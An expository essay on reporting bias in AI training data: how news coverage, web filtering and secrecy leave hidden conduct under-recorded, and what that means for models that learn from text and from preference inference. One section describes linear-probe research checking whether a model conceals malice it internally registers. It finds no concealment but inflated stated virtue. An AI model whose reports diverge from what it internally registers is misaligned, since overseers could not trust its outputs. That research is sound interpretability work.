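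News outlets also cover some kinds of crime more than others. MediaSmarts' *Crime news norms and practices* cites a finding that 75% of local crime stories are about violent crime and 17% about property crime. In the American victim survey, property crimes outnumber violent ones by about two to one. Together, these figures imply that a violent crime gets roughly nine times as much local coverage as a property crime. This estimate is crude, since the two sources may not cover the same places and years. But Dailey and Wenger (2016), in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, also found that six American daily newspapers concentrated on violence and greatly underreported nonviolent crime. MediaSmarts adds that American news neglects white-collar crime, even when it harms many people.

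The news covers murder at great length, burglary occasionally, and theft of office supplies hardly ever. A model that learned about crime from the news could easily overestimate how violent people are and underestimate how many of them break the law.

### What developers filter out

Developers discard some of what people do publish. Google researchers built C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, and removed every page that contained any word from a list of several hundred obscene or offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by subject. Only about 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics.

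The word list was particularly likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of pages containing the word "gay" and judged 36% to be neither sexual nor offensive. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with about 6% in White American English.

That last difference changes the ratio between the two groups' pages by a factor of about 1.6, small compared with the 18,000-fold skew between plane and car crashes. But the effect must be much larger for subjects that people can hardly discuss without using a listed word. The filter would probably remove a frank account of a couple's sex life but might keep a coy one. A support forum for rape victims could also lose many of its pages, which describe conduct that victims seldom report to the police.

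Developers have since moved toward blocking whole websites and using classifiers, programs that score each page. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported removing sites known for adult content and sites likely to hold a lot of personal information. It still counted "dirty words" to catch adult sites that its lists had missed. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had reduced the amount of erotic text in GPT-4's training data. Companies have good reasons to filter, but they rarely publish how much text each step removes on each subject, so outsiders can't calculate how filtering affects what a model learns about private life.

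### Green bananas

A language model is not necessarily as skewed as the text it was trained on. Researchers have tested this with the colors of everyday objects, which are easy to check. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is about four times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's color when it is the usual one.

For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colors. They compared the ratings with phrases in books and with the answers of 14 language models, all small by today's standards. For objects with one typical color, the most frequent phrase in books gave the right color 44% of the time, and the best language model did so 43% of the time. Overall, the models' answers were closer to the skewed proportions in the text than to people's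 ratings.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models on the same objects. After seeing five examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 82% of the single-color objects right and Google's PaLM got 81%. Smaller versions of the same models did worse. The smallest GPT-3's answers were closer to the book counts than to people's ratings, while the largest version's were closer to the ratings.

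This was good evidence that a model can do more than repeat the frequencies in its text, but it doesn't show how the larger models did it. They may have memorized longer passages that state an object's usual color, or learned that "most bananas" calls for a different answer from "a banana". The examples also helped a lot, since PaLM got only 53% right without them. Liu and colleagues thought it was too early to generalize from colors even to other facts about how things look.

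### Why hidden conduct is harder

Because everyone knows that bananas are yellow, writers seldom say so, but they often rely on readers knowing it, as when they call a raincoat banana-yellow or remark that the bananas are still green. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal what is normal without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

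People who steal from work have good reason not to write about it, and nobody else can mention a theft they don't know about. Some hidden conduct does leave indirect evidence, such as a sign asking staff not to take supplies home, an anonymous confession on a forum or a novel about adultery. A model can learn from these that the conduct exists and what it looks like. They are poor evidence of how common it is, because an employer could put up the same sign in response to one thief or fifty.

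The color tests were also easier, because a model only had to choose the most typical of 11 colors, whereas a useful belief about theft has to include a rate. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that five older models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, than to an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. The models were less reliable at telling likely events from unlikely ones, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring his nanny. Current models are far more capable, but questions about hidden conduct, such as employees stealing pens, are nearly always about how likely it is rather than whether it is possible.

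Language models have one advantage over the simple learner in the bias formula: their training text includes crime surveys, abortion statistics and estimates of tax evasion, which partly correct for what people hide. A model that has learned from this research might give a decent answer when asked directly how common a behavior is, but its predictions about a particular person might still fail to reflect the research.

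### The whistleblower's motives

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models portrayed people too favorably in a story about a whistleblower. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect from the evidence on unrecorded kindness, which suggested that public text probably makes everyday conduct look worse than it is.

In the story, Dr. Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Depending on the version, Bauer tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers rate 12 statements about Bauer's motives on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements cover duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm or humiliate the colleague. Other researchers had already collected ratings from two groups, with 125 and 742 participants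 after exclusions.

Wu and Shi gave the same story to Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model whose internal workings outsiders can inspect, and had it answer as 200 simulated people for each version. When Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It also rated his wish to harm lower than people did in every version. Gemma's ratings of duty as a motive matched people's when Bauer went to the compliance office but were 1.36 points higher when he went to the press.

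However, when Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated both his sense of duty and his concern for others lower than people did.

Four of Anthropic's Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also attributed kinder motives to the doctor who spoke up than people did, although the size of the gap varied a lot. Five models from other developers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same when Wu and Shi tested them earlier, so the pattern is not specific to one company's training.

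Rating questions can suggest ideas to readers, so Wu and Shi also compared free answers. In an earlier study, 201 people had read one of four versions of a story about Stephan, an insurance employee who discovers that colleagues have misled customers, and had written down why they thought he acted as he did. Between 8.5 and 16.3% of the readers of each version mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Such a wish appeared in 0 to 1% of Gemma's 100 answers to each version. Only about 50 people read each version, so the lowest human figure represents about four people, but the gap appears in all four versions.

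Adding one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55 and 93%, while adding an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair left it between 0 and 7%. Gemma's training text plainly contained enough about spite for the model to link it to a motive, but the model was less likely than the human readers to infer spite when the story gave no particular reason to. Missing records could produce this sort of error, since a few vivid accounts can teach a model what an act looks like but not how often it occurs.

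There is no right answer about a fictional man's motives, so these results can't show that Gemma is wrong. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers. Public text may also portray whistleblowers unusually favorably, because journalists often depend on them and tend to write about those whose complaints proved justified. The results come from two similar stories about one kind of hero, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about how models see people in general.

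### Comparing what a model registers with what it reports

Gemma might give low ratings for malice because it detects none, or because its training taught it not to report the malice it detects. Wu and Shi tried to find out which with linear probes, simple formulas that use the numbers inside a model to estimate how strongly an idea is present. They trained one probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the person's reason for acting.

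They took the probe's reading just before Gemma gave its rating, then put the reading and the rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one. If Gemma were concealing malice, the probe's reading would be higher than the rating. The results below are for the doctor who went to the compliance office.

| Motive | Internal reading | Stated rating |
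|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's internal readings and its ratings were both low for self-interest and the wish to harm, and they did not differ significantly, so Wu and Shi found no sign of hidden suspicion. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the internal readings. Gemma even rated this doctor higher for duty than it rated texts that stated duty as the motive.

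The malice probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated outright that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, as it should if the probe detects malice. The self-interest probe is less convincing. A sentence about the two doctors competing for a job raised Gemma's rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. The probe may therefore miss self-interest that a story only implies, and the apparent agreement in the table is weaker evidence for that motive.

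Wu and Shi also altered Gemma's internal numbers directly. Strengthening the pattern associated with malice raised the model's ratings of both malice and self-interest to about the human level. It also raised the rating for concern for others, which was already too high, so no single adjustment reproduced human judgments. They conclude that the two errors need different remedies. A developer could in principle correct inflated virtue by adjusting the model's answers, but if a model registers too little malice, adjusting its answers can't recover what is missing.

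### Assuming that people are sensible

Models can also overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems, such as a sure $5 against an even chance of $10. Being rational here means always taking the option with the higher average payout. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule, while the choices GPT-4o predicted for them had a correlation of 0.94. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

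The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that editing removes mistakes from books, articles and blog posts. If so, this would be a case of missing records, because lapses of judgment would be cut before publication. But GPT-4o predicted highly rational choices only when it reasoned step by step. When it answered immediately, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rational choice. A bias learned from edited text should also appear in quick answers. It seems at least as likely that the model worked out the better bet and then assumed that people would take it. Bini and Jin (2026) found that advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally, so a model that predicts people's behavior by solving the problem itself would overestimate how rational they are.

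People make the same mistake about one another. GPT-4o's inferences about a person's preferences, based on that person's choices, had a correlation of 0.97 with human inferences. A model could therefore have learned a flattering theory of human behavior from text in which people explain each other's actions, even if that text left nothing out.

### Respondents who give the approved answer

Market researchers and social scientists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for survey participants. The researcher describes a person's age, politics and other traits, then asks the model to answer as that person. Comparing the model's answers with those from a real survey is a convenient way to test what it has learned about people.

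*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) used three language models to simulate how 5,441 imaginary Americans would answer ten questions from a 2020 election survey. The simulated answers leaned toward socially desirable options, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance. On every question with a clearly desirable option, that option was also the more left-wing one, so political bias in the models could explain some of the result.

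The real survey is also an imperfect standard, because people skew their answers to interviewers in the same direction. A model that matched those answers exactly would have learned only what people say in surveys. If the real respondents exaggerated their tolerance, the simulated ones were further from the truth than the comparison suggests.

Chapala and colleagues tried several ways of getting franker answers from language models. Urging the models to be sincere had no consistent effect. Asking what "this respondent" would think, a technique that also works on people, brought two of the three models' answers closer to the survey, though most of the average improvements might not extend to other questions. Rewording a question can't add records that were missing from the training data, so to the extent that it helps, the model must already have learned something that its earlier answers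 left out.

Chapala and colleagues suspect that the cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and behave as they want. Developers deliberately discourage models from expressing prejudice, and a model may then struggle to imitate a prejudiced person. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) similarly describes the answers of models trained on human feedback as "overly sanitized". The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment could not test it because all three models had been through post-training.

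### Simulated answers against real ones

Newer models have not solved the wider problem. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models against the American General Social Survey and World Values Survey data from 63 countries. They compared each model with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. The models at best matched the table on the American questions and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on the international ones.

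The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained about 67% in one model's simulated answers. The larger models were at least as bad as the smallest. Reporting bias could cause this mistake, since people write more about political opponents who disagree than about opponents who share an opinion of banks. The prompt could equally be the cause, since it describes a person by a handful of labels, which makes the model more likely to use them.

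Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models answer questionnaires that 263 Lithuanian employees had filled in anonymously, including one on counterproductive behavior at work. The best model scored 0.81 for overall resemblance to the human data, slightly below the 0.82 scored by a statistical formula that used no language model. The simulated employees also gave more uniform answers than the real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists several other studies in which simulated samples varied too little or turned groups into caricatures.

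Some of language models' errors come more from how they read a description than from what they have learned about people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to descriptions of moral and immoral acts. People strongly condemned someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" but were roughly neutral about someone who did it "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini rated both acts about equally wrong. A model that relies on familiar wording could misjudge an unfamiliar act even if it had learned from complete behavioral records.

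Researchers can correct some of these errors with a small amount of human data. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that calibration can produce unbiased estimates for a population, even though individual answers remain hard to predict. For a habit that people conceal, however, the human answers used for calibration would have the same gap that the researcher wants to fill.

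### A test on people who inject drugs

*Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind, 2026) comes closest to testing models on hidden conduct, in this case injecting drugs. The researchers gave three models 224 profiles based on people who inject drugs in Chicago and had them predict each person's behavior twice, once with stable housing and once while homeless. The researchers then checked whether the predictions agreed with 28 relationships from published research, such as higher rates of public injection among homeless people.

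When asked directly for the direction of each relationship, the models were right 82 to 93% of the time, but their simulated drug users reproduced only 46 to 68% of the relationships. This was partly because two of the models gave every simulated user the same value for some behaviors, which left no relationship to measure. The simulations also contradicted the models' direct answers. All three models correctly stated that people who inject more tend to smoke or snort drugs less, but in Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulations, people who injected more also smoked and snorted much more, with a correlation of 0.85.

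A model trained on the research will not necessarily use it. It could give the official estimate of how many people do something shameful and still portray individuals who hardly ever do it. This matters when someone asks for advice about a particular spouse or employee, because the model then has to predict a person's behavior rather than recite a statistic.

Mao and colleagues tested the direction of relationships, and much of the research they used relied on what drug users told interviewers. None of the tests described here compares a model's estimate with an independently known rate of hidden conduct. Abortion would be a good subject for such a test, because clinics count abortions and women report only about 40% of them to interviewers. A researcher could have a model answer as thousands of individual women and see whether the total was closer to the clinics' figure or the interviewers'.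 A total closer to the clinics' figure would suggest that the model had learned what people do rather than what they admit.

### Missing records, filters and post-training

A finished model might underestimate how many people steal from work for several reasons. Thieves may never have written about it, or a filter may have removed the pages where they did. The model may also have learned a realistic rate from its text, and post-training then made it reluctant to accuse people. Any of these would produce the same low answer, and most of the tests above examined only finished models.

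The color studies come closest to testing the text alone, because they mostly used models trained only to predict text. Wu and Shi's probes show where in Gemma an error appears, but not how it got there. Post-training changes a model's internal numbers as well as its answers, so it could have removed the malice that the probes failed to find. The inflated virtue that appears when Gemma answers looks more like an effect of post-training, though Wu and Shi say their measurements can't establish that.

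Comparing the finished Gemma model's ratings with those of the version that had not been through post-training was uninformative, because the earlier version barely used the rating scale. Its ratings for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite differed by only about half a point, compared with more than two points for the finished model. The earlier version's internal readings for malice were no higher than the finished model's. This hints that post-training did not remove the malice, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one motive in one small model.

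A better set of comparisons would change one thing at a time.

| Comparison | What the difference reveals |
|---|---|
| The same model before and after post-training | The effect of post-training |
| Two models trained on the same text, with and without the filter, and no post-training | The effect of the filter |
| A model with no filter or post-training, and the true rate of the conduct | Missing records, together with every other source of error |

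Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20% of employees steal. A model trained on unfiltered text estimates 8%, one trained on filtered text estimates 5%, and the filtered model estimates 3% after post-training. Filtering then accounts for three percentage points of the error and post-training for two. The other 12 points come partly from missing records, but also from fiction, the model's poor reasoning, and the fact that petty theft is often too dull to write about.

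Researchers could isolate the effect of missing records by deleting 99% of the passages in which people mention doing something they discuss freely, such as cycling to work. They would train one model on the full text and an otherwise identical one on the cut text, with no filter or post-training for either. Any consistent difference between the two models' estimates would then be due to the deletions. If the second model simply reproduced the frequency of mentions in its training text, its estimate of the odds that someone cycles would fall by a factor of about 100. A smaller fall would mean that it had partly inferred how common cycling is from the remaining text, such as complaints about bike racks.

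Deleting passages at random would understate the effects of secrecy, because people who hide something also suppress the clues, and the cases that do come out tend to be severe. A more realistic experiment would remove first-person accounts and passing allusions but keep news stories and court reports. It would also need several large models, which are expensive to train, because in the color studies only the larger models did much better than simple phrase counts.

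## Whether hidden conduct shows what people value

Even if researchers could count every hidden act and correct a learner's estimates of how often people cheat on their taxes or give money away in secret, the learner would still need a way to determine whether these acts are good evidence of what people value. That depends partly on why people hid them.

### Sincerity, lapses and fear

People may show their real preferences when nobody is watching. Since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, economists have often inferred what people want from what they choose instead of what they say, an approach they call revealed preference. A private choice looks like especially good evidence because the person isn't trying to win approval or avoid punishment. The economist Timur Kuran studied how social pressure leads people to misrepresent what they want in public, which he called "preference falsification."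 One of his main examples is communist Eastern Europe, where many people who disliked their governments supported them in public until 1989. An observer who relied on public behavior would have expected those governments to last.

In the bias formula, the public record reflects both R(a), the reward of doing something, and V(a), the value of having others know about it. A record of what people do in secret would seem to reflect only R(a).

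But a hidden act may be a lapse the person regrets. The woman who lets her family believe she has quit smoking, then smokes on her way to work, may want to be a nonsmoker. If so, she hides the cigarette partly because she agrees with her family about smoking, and what she does in front of them is closer to her values than what she does alone.

People may also hide an act only because they fear how others will react. Where homosexuality was a crime, gay men hid their relationships from the police, their employers and often their parents. Their secrecy was good evidence of how others treated them, but no evidence that the relationships were wrong or that the men thought so.

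These explanations call for different corrections. A learner that assumed people are more sincere in private would give hidden acts extra weight, and one that assumed hidden acts are lapses would discount them. One that assumed people hide acts out of fear would give those acts the same weight as any others.

### Four cases

No single explanation works for every kind of hidden conduct.

| Hidden act | Sincerity | Lapse | Fear |
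|---|---|---|---|
| An illegal gay relationship | Fits | Mostly fails | Fits |
| Unreported cash income | Fits in part | Fits some evaders | Explains the secrecy but doesn't excuse the act |
| Secret gambling | Doubtful | Often fits | Fits in part |
| An anonymous gift | Usually fits | Fails | Fits some donors |

A man in 1950s England who was in love with another man might sincerely want the relationship but hide it because he feared the law. Calling the relationship a lapse from his values would be a bad mistake, but an observer at the time could have found evidence for that view, because some gay men asked doctors to cure them. Their regret was real, but much of it came from living among people who condemned them. Regret is therefore an unreliable sign that an act conflicts with someone's values.

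Ordinary sex between spouses doesn't fit any of the explanations well. For a couple who close the bedroom door, being alone is part of what they want. They needn't be ashamed or afraid, and they aren't pretending to be celibate.

A plumber who leaves cash jobs off his tax return evidently prefers the money to obeying the law, at least when he expects to get away with it. His conduct shows little about his other values, since he may also want well-funded hospitals and strict enforcement against everyone else.

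Fear explains the plumber's silence as well as it explains the gay man's. The important difference is that tax evasion makes other people pay more or receive less. A learner can't detect this difference from how carefully each man hides his conduct. It has to consider who bears the cost and whether that matters morally.

When a woman gambles in secret after promising her husband to stop, the best evidence of what she values may be something other than her bets. Many casinos let people sign up to be turned away. If she has done so, she has gone to some trouble to stop herself, which suggests that the bets are lapses. Another woman might place the same bets, enjoy them and hide them only to avoid an argument. Someone who looked only at the bets would infer that gambling has the same reward for both women.

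An anonymous donor gets no public credit, so the gift is fairly good evidence of concern for the recipient. Secrecy alone is no reason to treat the gift as a lapse. Fear may be part of the reason for hiding it if the gift is embarrassingly small or the donor worries about seeming boastful. In the second case, the secrecy shows respect for a norm against boasting, but the gift itself breaks no rule.

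Hidden conduct is better evidence of what people value if they would continue it once exposure became safe. When the law and public opinion changed, gay couples came into the open instead of separating, which is strong evidence that their relationships had not been lapses. But this evidence came decades later, and a learner with only the earlier record would have had to guess whether the couples would stay together.

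### Misjudging what other people think

Public behavior can mislead participants as well as outsiders. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group systematically misjudge one another's attitudes, feelings or private behavior. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, credits the concept to the psychologist Floyd Allport. Allport's student Daniel Katz found an early example when he surveyed American college students. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to exclude them. The students who favored admission wrongly believed they were in the minority.

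Miller cites a later experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues on Saudi men's views about women working outside the home. The researchers brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives.

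The men may have exaggerated their support to please the researchers, but that would not easily explain why correcting their beliefs about what others thought changed what they and their wives did. Many had apparently been conforming to a view that few of them held. People who hide their chatbot use may also be overestimating how many others disapprove of it.

Miller explains that people in large groups judge the whole group by its most visible members, who are often unrepresentative. In prisons, the guards and inmates with the most hard-line views tended to act as spokesmen, so each side looked more hostile to the other than it was. Students at Vassar, a liberal American college, likewise overestimated how liberal their classmates were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were the most outspoken.

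A learner that relies on public text is in much the same position as those students. Its evidence comes from the people most willing to speak and the many others who go along with them, so it could easily conclude that a group values a rule that most members would privately be glad to drop. Popitz worried that exposing hidden violations would weaken useful norms, but the Saudi experiment suggests that ignorance can also preserve norms that most people don't want.

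### Russell on learning from bad behavior

Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, is the best-known advocate of having machines learn human preferences from behavior. He proposes that machines should have the sole purpose of satisfying human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he defines behavior broadly to include inaction, requests and commands, as well as the objects people make and the institutions they build.

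Russell also expects machines to learn from the written record. In *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, he argues that data is plentiful because almost everything people have written or filmed concerns human actions and our responses to them. In a contribution to Edge, he calls the evidence about our attitudes to those actions crucial. Such evidence helps because an account of a theft usually makes clear that somebody objected to it. But public attitudes can be as unrepresentative as public acts, as the fraternity votes show.

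Russell (2017) argues in *3 principles for creating safer AI* that a machine that studied people wouldn't pick up their vices, because learning about a preference is different from adopting it. His first example is someone who sneaks downstairs at night to take food from the fridge. The machine has no goals of its own, so it would try to understand why the person does this and perhaps help them resist. It might similarly learn that a passport official takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school, and it would then help him pay for the school rather than start stealing. Russell makes the same point in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where a robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that she wants coffee without wanting any itself.

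The reply works for a machine designed to separate knowing about a vice from having it. It applies less well to language models, which first learn to imitate text, including the vices expressed in it. Developers have to create the separation in post-training.

A machine that doesn't adopt a cruel preference might still help someone satisfy it. Russell acknowledges that some people are evil and that a robot would need a way to filter out their values. He suggests a test based on Kant's ethics. It would reject preferences that give no weight to other people's well-being, because if everyone had them, nobody would get much of what they wanted. In 2022 he still listed the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems. According to Quanta Magazine, his gut feeling is that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. They would first have to decide which preferences are harmful,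 and they can't do that just by counting what people do.

The bribery example also depends on knowing the official's motive. A learner that didn't know about the school fees would see only a man taking money. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell describes someone pressing buttons at a cash machine. The person could be withdrawing money, stealing it with a secret code or acting in a film, and a nearby camera crew would show that it was a film. When people hide what they do, they often hide such clues too. Russell suggests that machines could learn about motives from novels, which sometimes reveal what a character is thinking. Novels can show which motives are possible, but they are poor evidence of which ones are common.

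When an interviewer asked about machines reading literature, Russell said that books are very biased evidence because they mostly describe kings, princes and elite white men, but he expected a machine to be able to allow for this. Correcting for missing acts is harder than correcting for missing kinds of people, because a census shows how many farmers there were for every prince but doesn't count affairs or secret acts of kindness.

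### Why a complete record would not be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an "easy goal inference problem" in which no behavioral data are missing. The learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, including everything the person would do in secret. Its task is to find any reasonable description of what the person wants. Christiano argued that even this problem was unsolved, because the learner would still have to separate the person's values from their mistakes.

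Suppose the woman who gambles does so on 73% of her free evenings. With β = 1, the noisy-choice model implies that gambling is worth one unit more to her than staying home. But the same 73% also fits an account in which gambling is worth one unit less to her than staying home and a craving adds two units to its pull. Because both accounts predict the same behavior, her behavior alone can't show whether it would help her to book her a table at the casino or to block the betting sites.

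If a gambler has put herself on a casino's banned list, her bets seem to reflect a craving rather than her values. That conclusion assumes she was acting on her values when she signed up and not when she placed the bets. An observer could say instead that she enjoys gambling and signed up in a moment of panic. Most people would find this less plausible, but they would be relying on assumptions about what a sensible person wants, which they could not get from a longer list of her actions.

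Christiano's argument also shows why making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way engineers improve it, doesn't solve the problem. A perfectly accurate model of the gambler would predict every bet, and a machine that copied it would gamble exactly as she does. To serve her better than she does, the machine would have to identify which of her choices not to copy. Christiano suspects that describing all the ways people go wrong would be about as hard as describing human behavior completely.

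The argument still leaves room for learning from behavior. People infer each other's aims well enough to live together, and Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. In Russell's chess example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser wanted to lose. We avoid this mistake because we already know the aim of chess, but people don't agree in the same way on the aim of a marriage or a night out.

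In Carroll's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 podcast interview, Russell says the gap between an ideal person with stable, consistent preferences and an actual human being is probably the hardest conceptual part of his research program. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of his 2019 book, objects that his approach requires researchers to get one component after another right, including the model of human mistakes.

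The reviewer finds another design more robust, in which the machine estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest rating. It wouldn't have to work out whether the gambler's bets or her promises reflect her real values, only what she would approve of on reflection. Hidden conduct would still be a problem, though, because the machine would have to learn about approval from judgments that people are willing to give, and these are subject to social desirability bias. Many people in 1950s England would also have condemned gay relationships however long they thought about it.

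### Whether to use private data

Private data could still correct some serious errors. A learner that rarely sees violence in the home will overestimate how safe homes are, and may give poor advice to someone who is being hurt. Private data could also benefit people with a stigmatized habit if the public record consists mostly of the worst cases. Some of the data would be cheap to obtain, since AI companies already hold chatbot logs.

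People also value privacy. If inaction counts as behavior, as Russell proposes, then not telling anyone is also evidence of a preference. A machine built to satisfy human preferences can't consistently treat someone's secret affair as evidence of what they want and ignore their effort to hide it. Reading someone's diary to learn their preferences can violate their preference for privacy.

Consent is often missing or incomplete. The WildChat users agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, but the girlfriend whose video one of them complained about did not. The clients of HSBC's Swiss bank never agreed to have their records leaked. Tax authorities had a strong claim to those records because they were enforcing a law, but a developer who wants a fuller picture of human nature has no comparable claim to anyone's bank statements or diary.

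Exposure also harms some people more than others. Someone who has had an illegal abortion, or who is gay in a country that punishes homosexuality, could lose a job, a family or their freedom. Many of these people stay out of the public record because disclosure is dangerous, so a project to fill the record's gaps will tend to put the most vulnerable people at the greatest risk. Removing names protects them only partly, because the details of a long conversation can identify the person who wrote it.

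Collecting private data can make it less useful. People confide in a chatbot partly because they think the conversation is private. If they learn that a developer will study it, many will leave out whatever they least want known. The logs would then start to have the same gaps as the public record they were supposed to correct.

Christiano's argument further weakens the case for private data. More complete records would show how often people do things and in what circumstances, but they wouldn't separate values from mistakes. Some of the gain could also be had with much less loss of privacy.

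### Totals and volunteers

To correct the bias formula, the learner needs to estimate how often people do each kind of act, but doesn't need to know who did it. Clinic counts, sewage samples and randomized response can all supply these estimates without identifying individuals.

A learner can tell little about motives from totals, but could study memoirs, interviews and conversations that people have knowingly donated. Volunteers are unrepresentative, and people with the most to lose will usually stay away, so these accounts are a bad guide to how common a behavior is. They can still help explain why a person might gamble in secret or hide a gift. A learner can reasonably use the totals to estimate frequency and the accounts to find the range of possible reasons.

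Even under this compromise, a total can harm a group without identifying any individual. If a sewage sample from one dormitory contained a lot of cocaine, everyone who lived there could come under suspicion. Combining samples from a whole city would reduce the risk but lose local detail. The methods that protect people best are also too imprecise to measure rare acts, including some of the most harmful ones. Random audits mostly miss tax evasion by the very rich. For conduct like this, an authority with a legal duty to investigate could publish totals, so AI developers would not need to see the files.

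Some gaps will remain, and Russell's insistence on uncertainty is useful in dealing with them. Quanta Magazine describes a robot deciding whether to book a woman an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in that range is equally likely and she knows what the booking is worth to her, asking first raises the average to +18, because she will refuse whenever the value is negative.

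Asking is therefore worth 8 units more than going ahead, provided that the question does no harm. A question about a hotel room is harmless, but one about a secret habit could cause her more than 8 units of embarrassment or fear, and she might not answer truthfully. The machine would then do better to leave the subject alone until she raised it.
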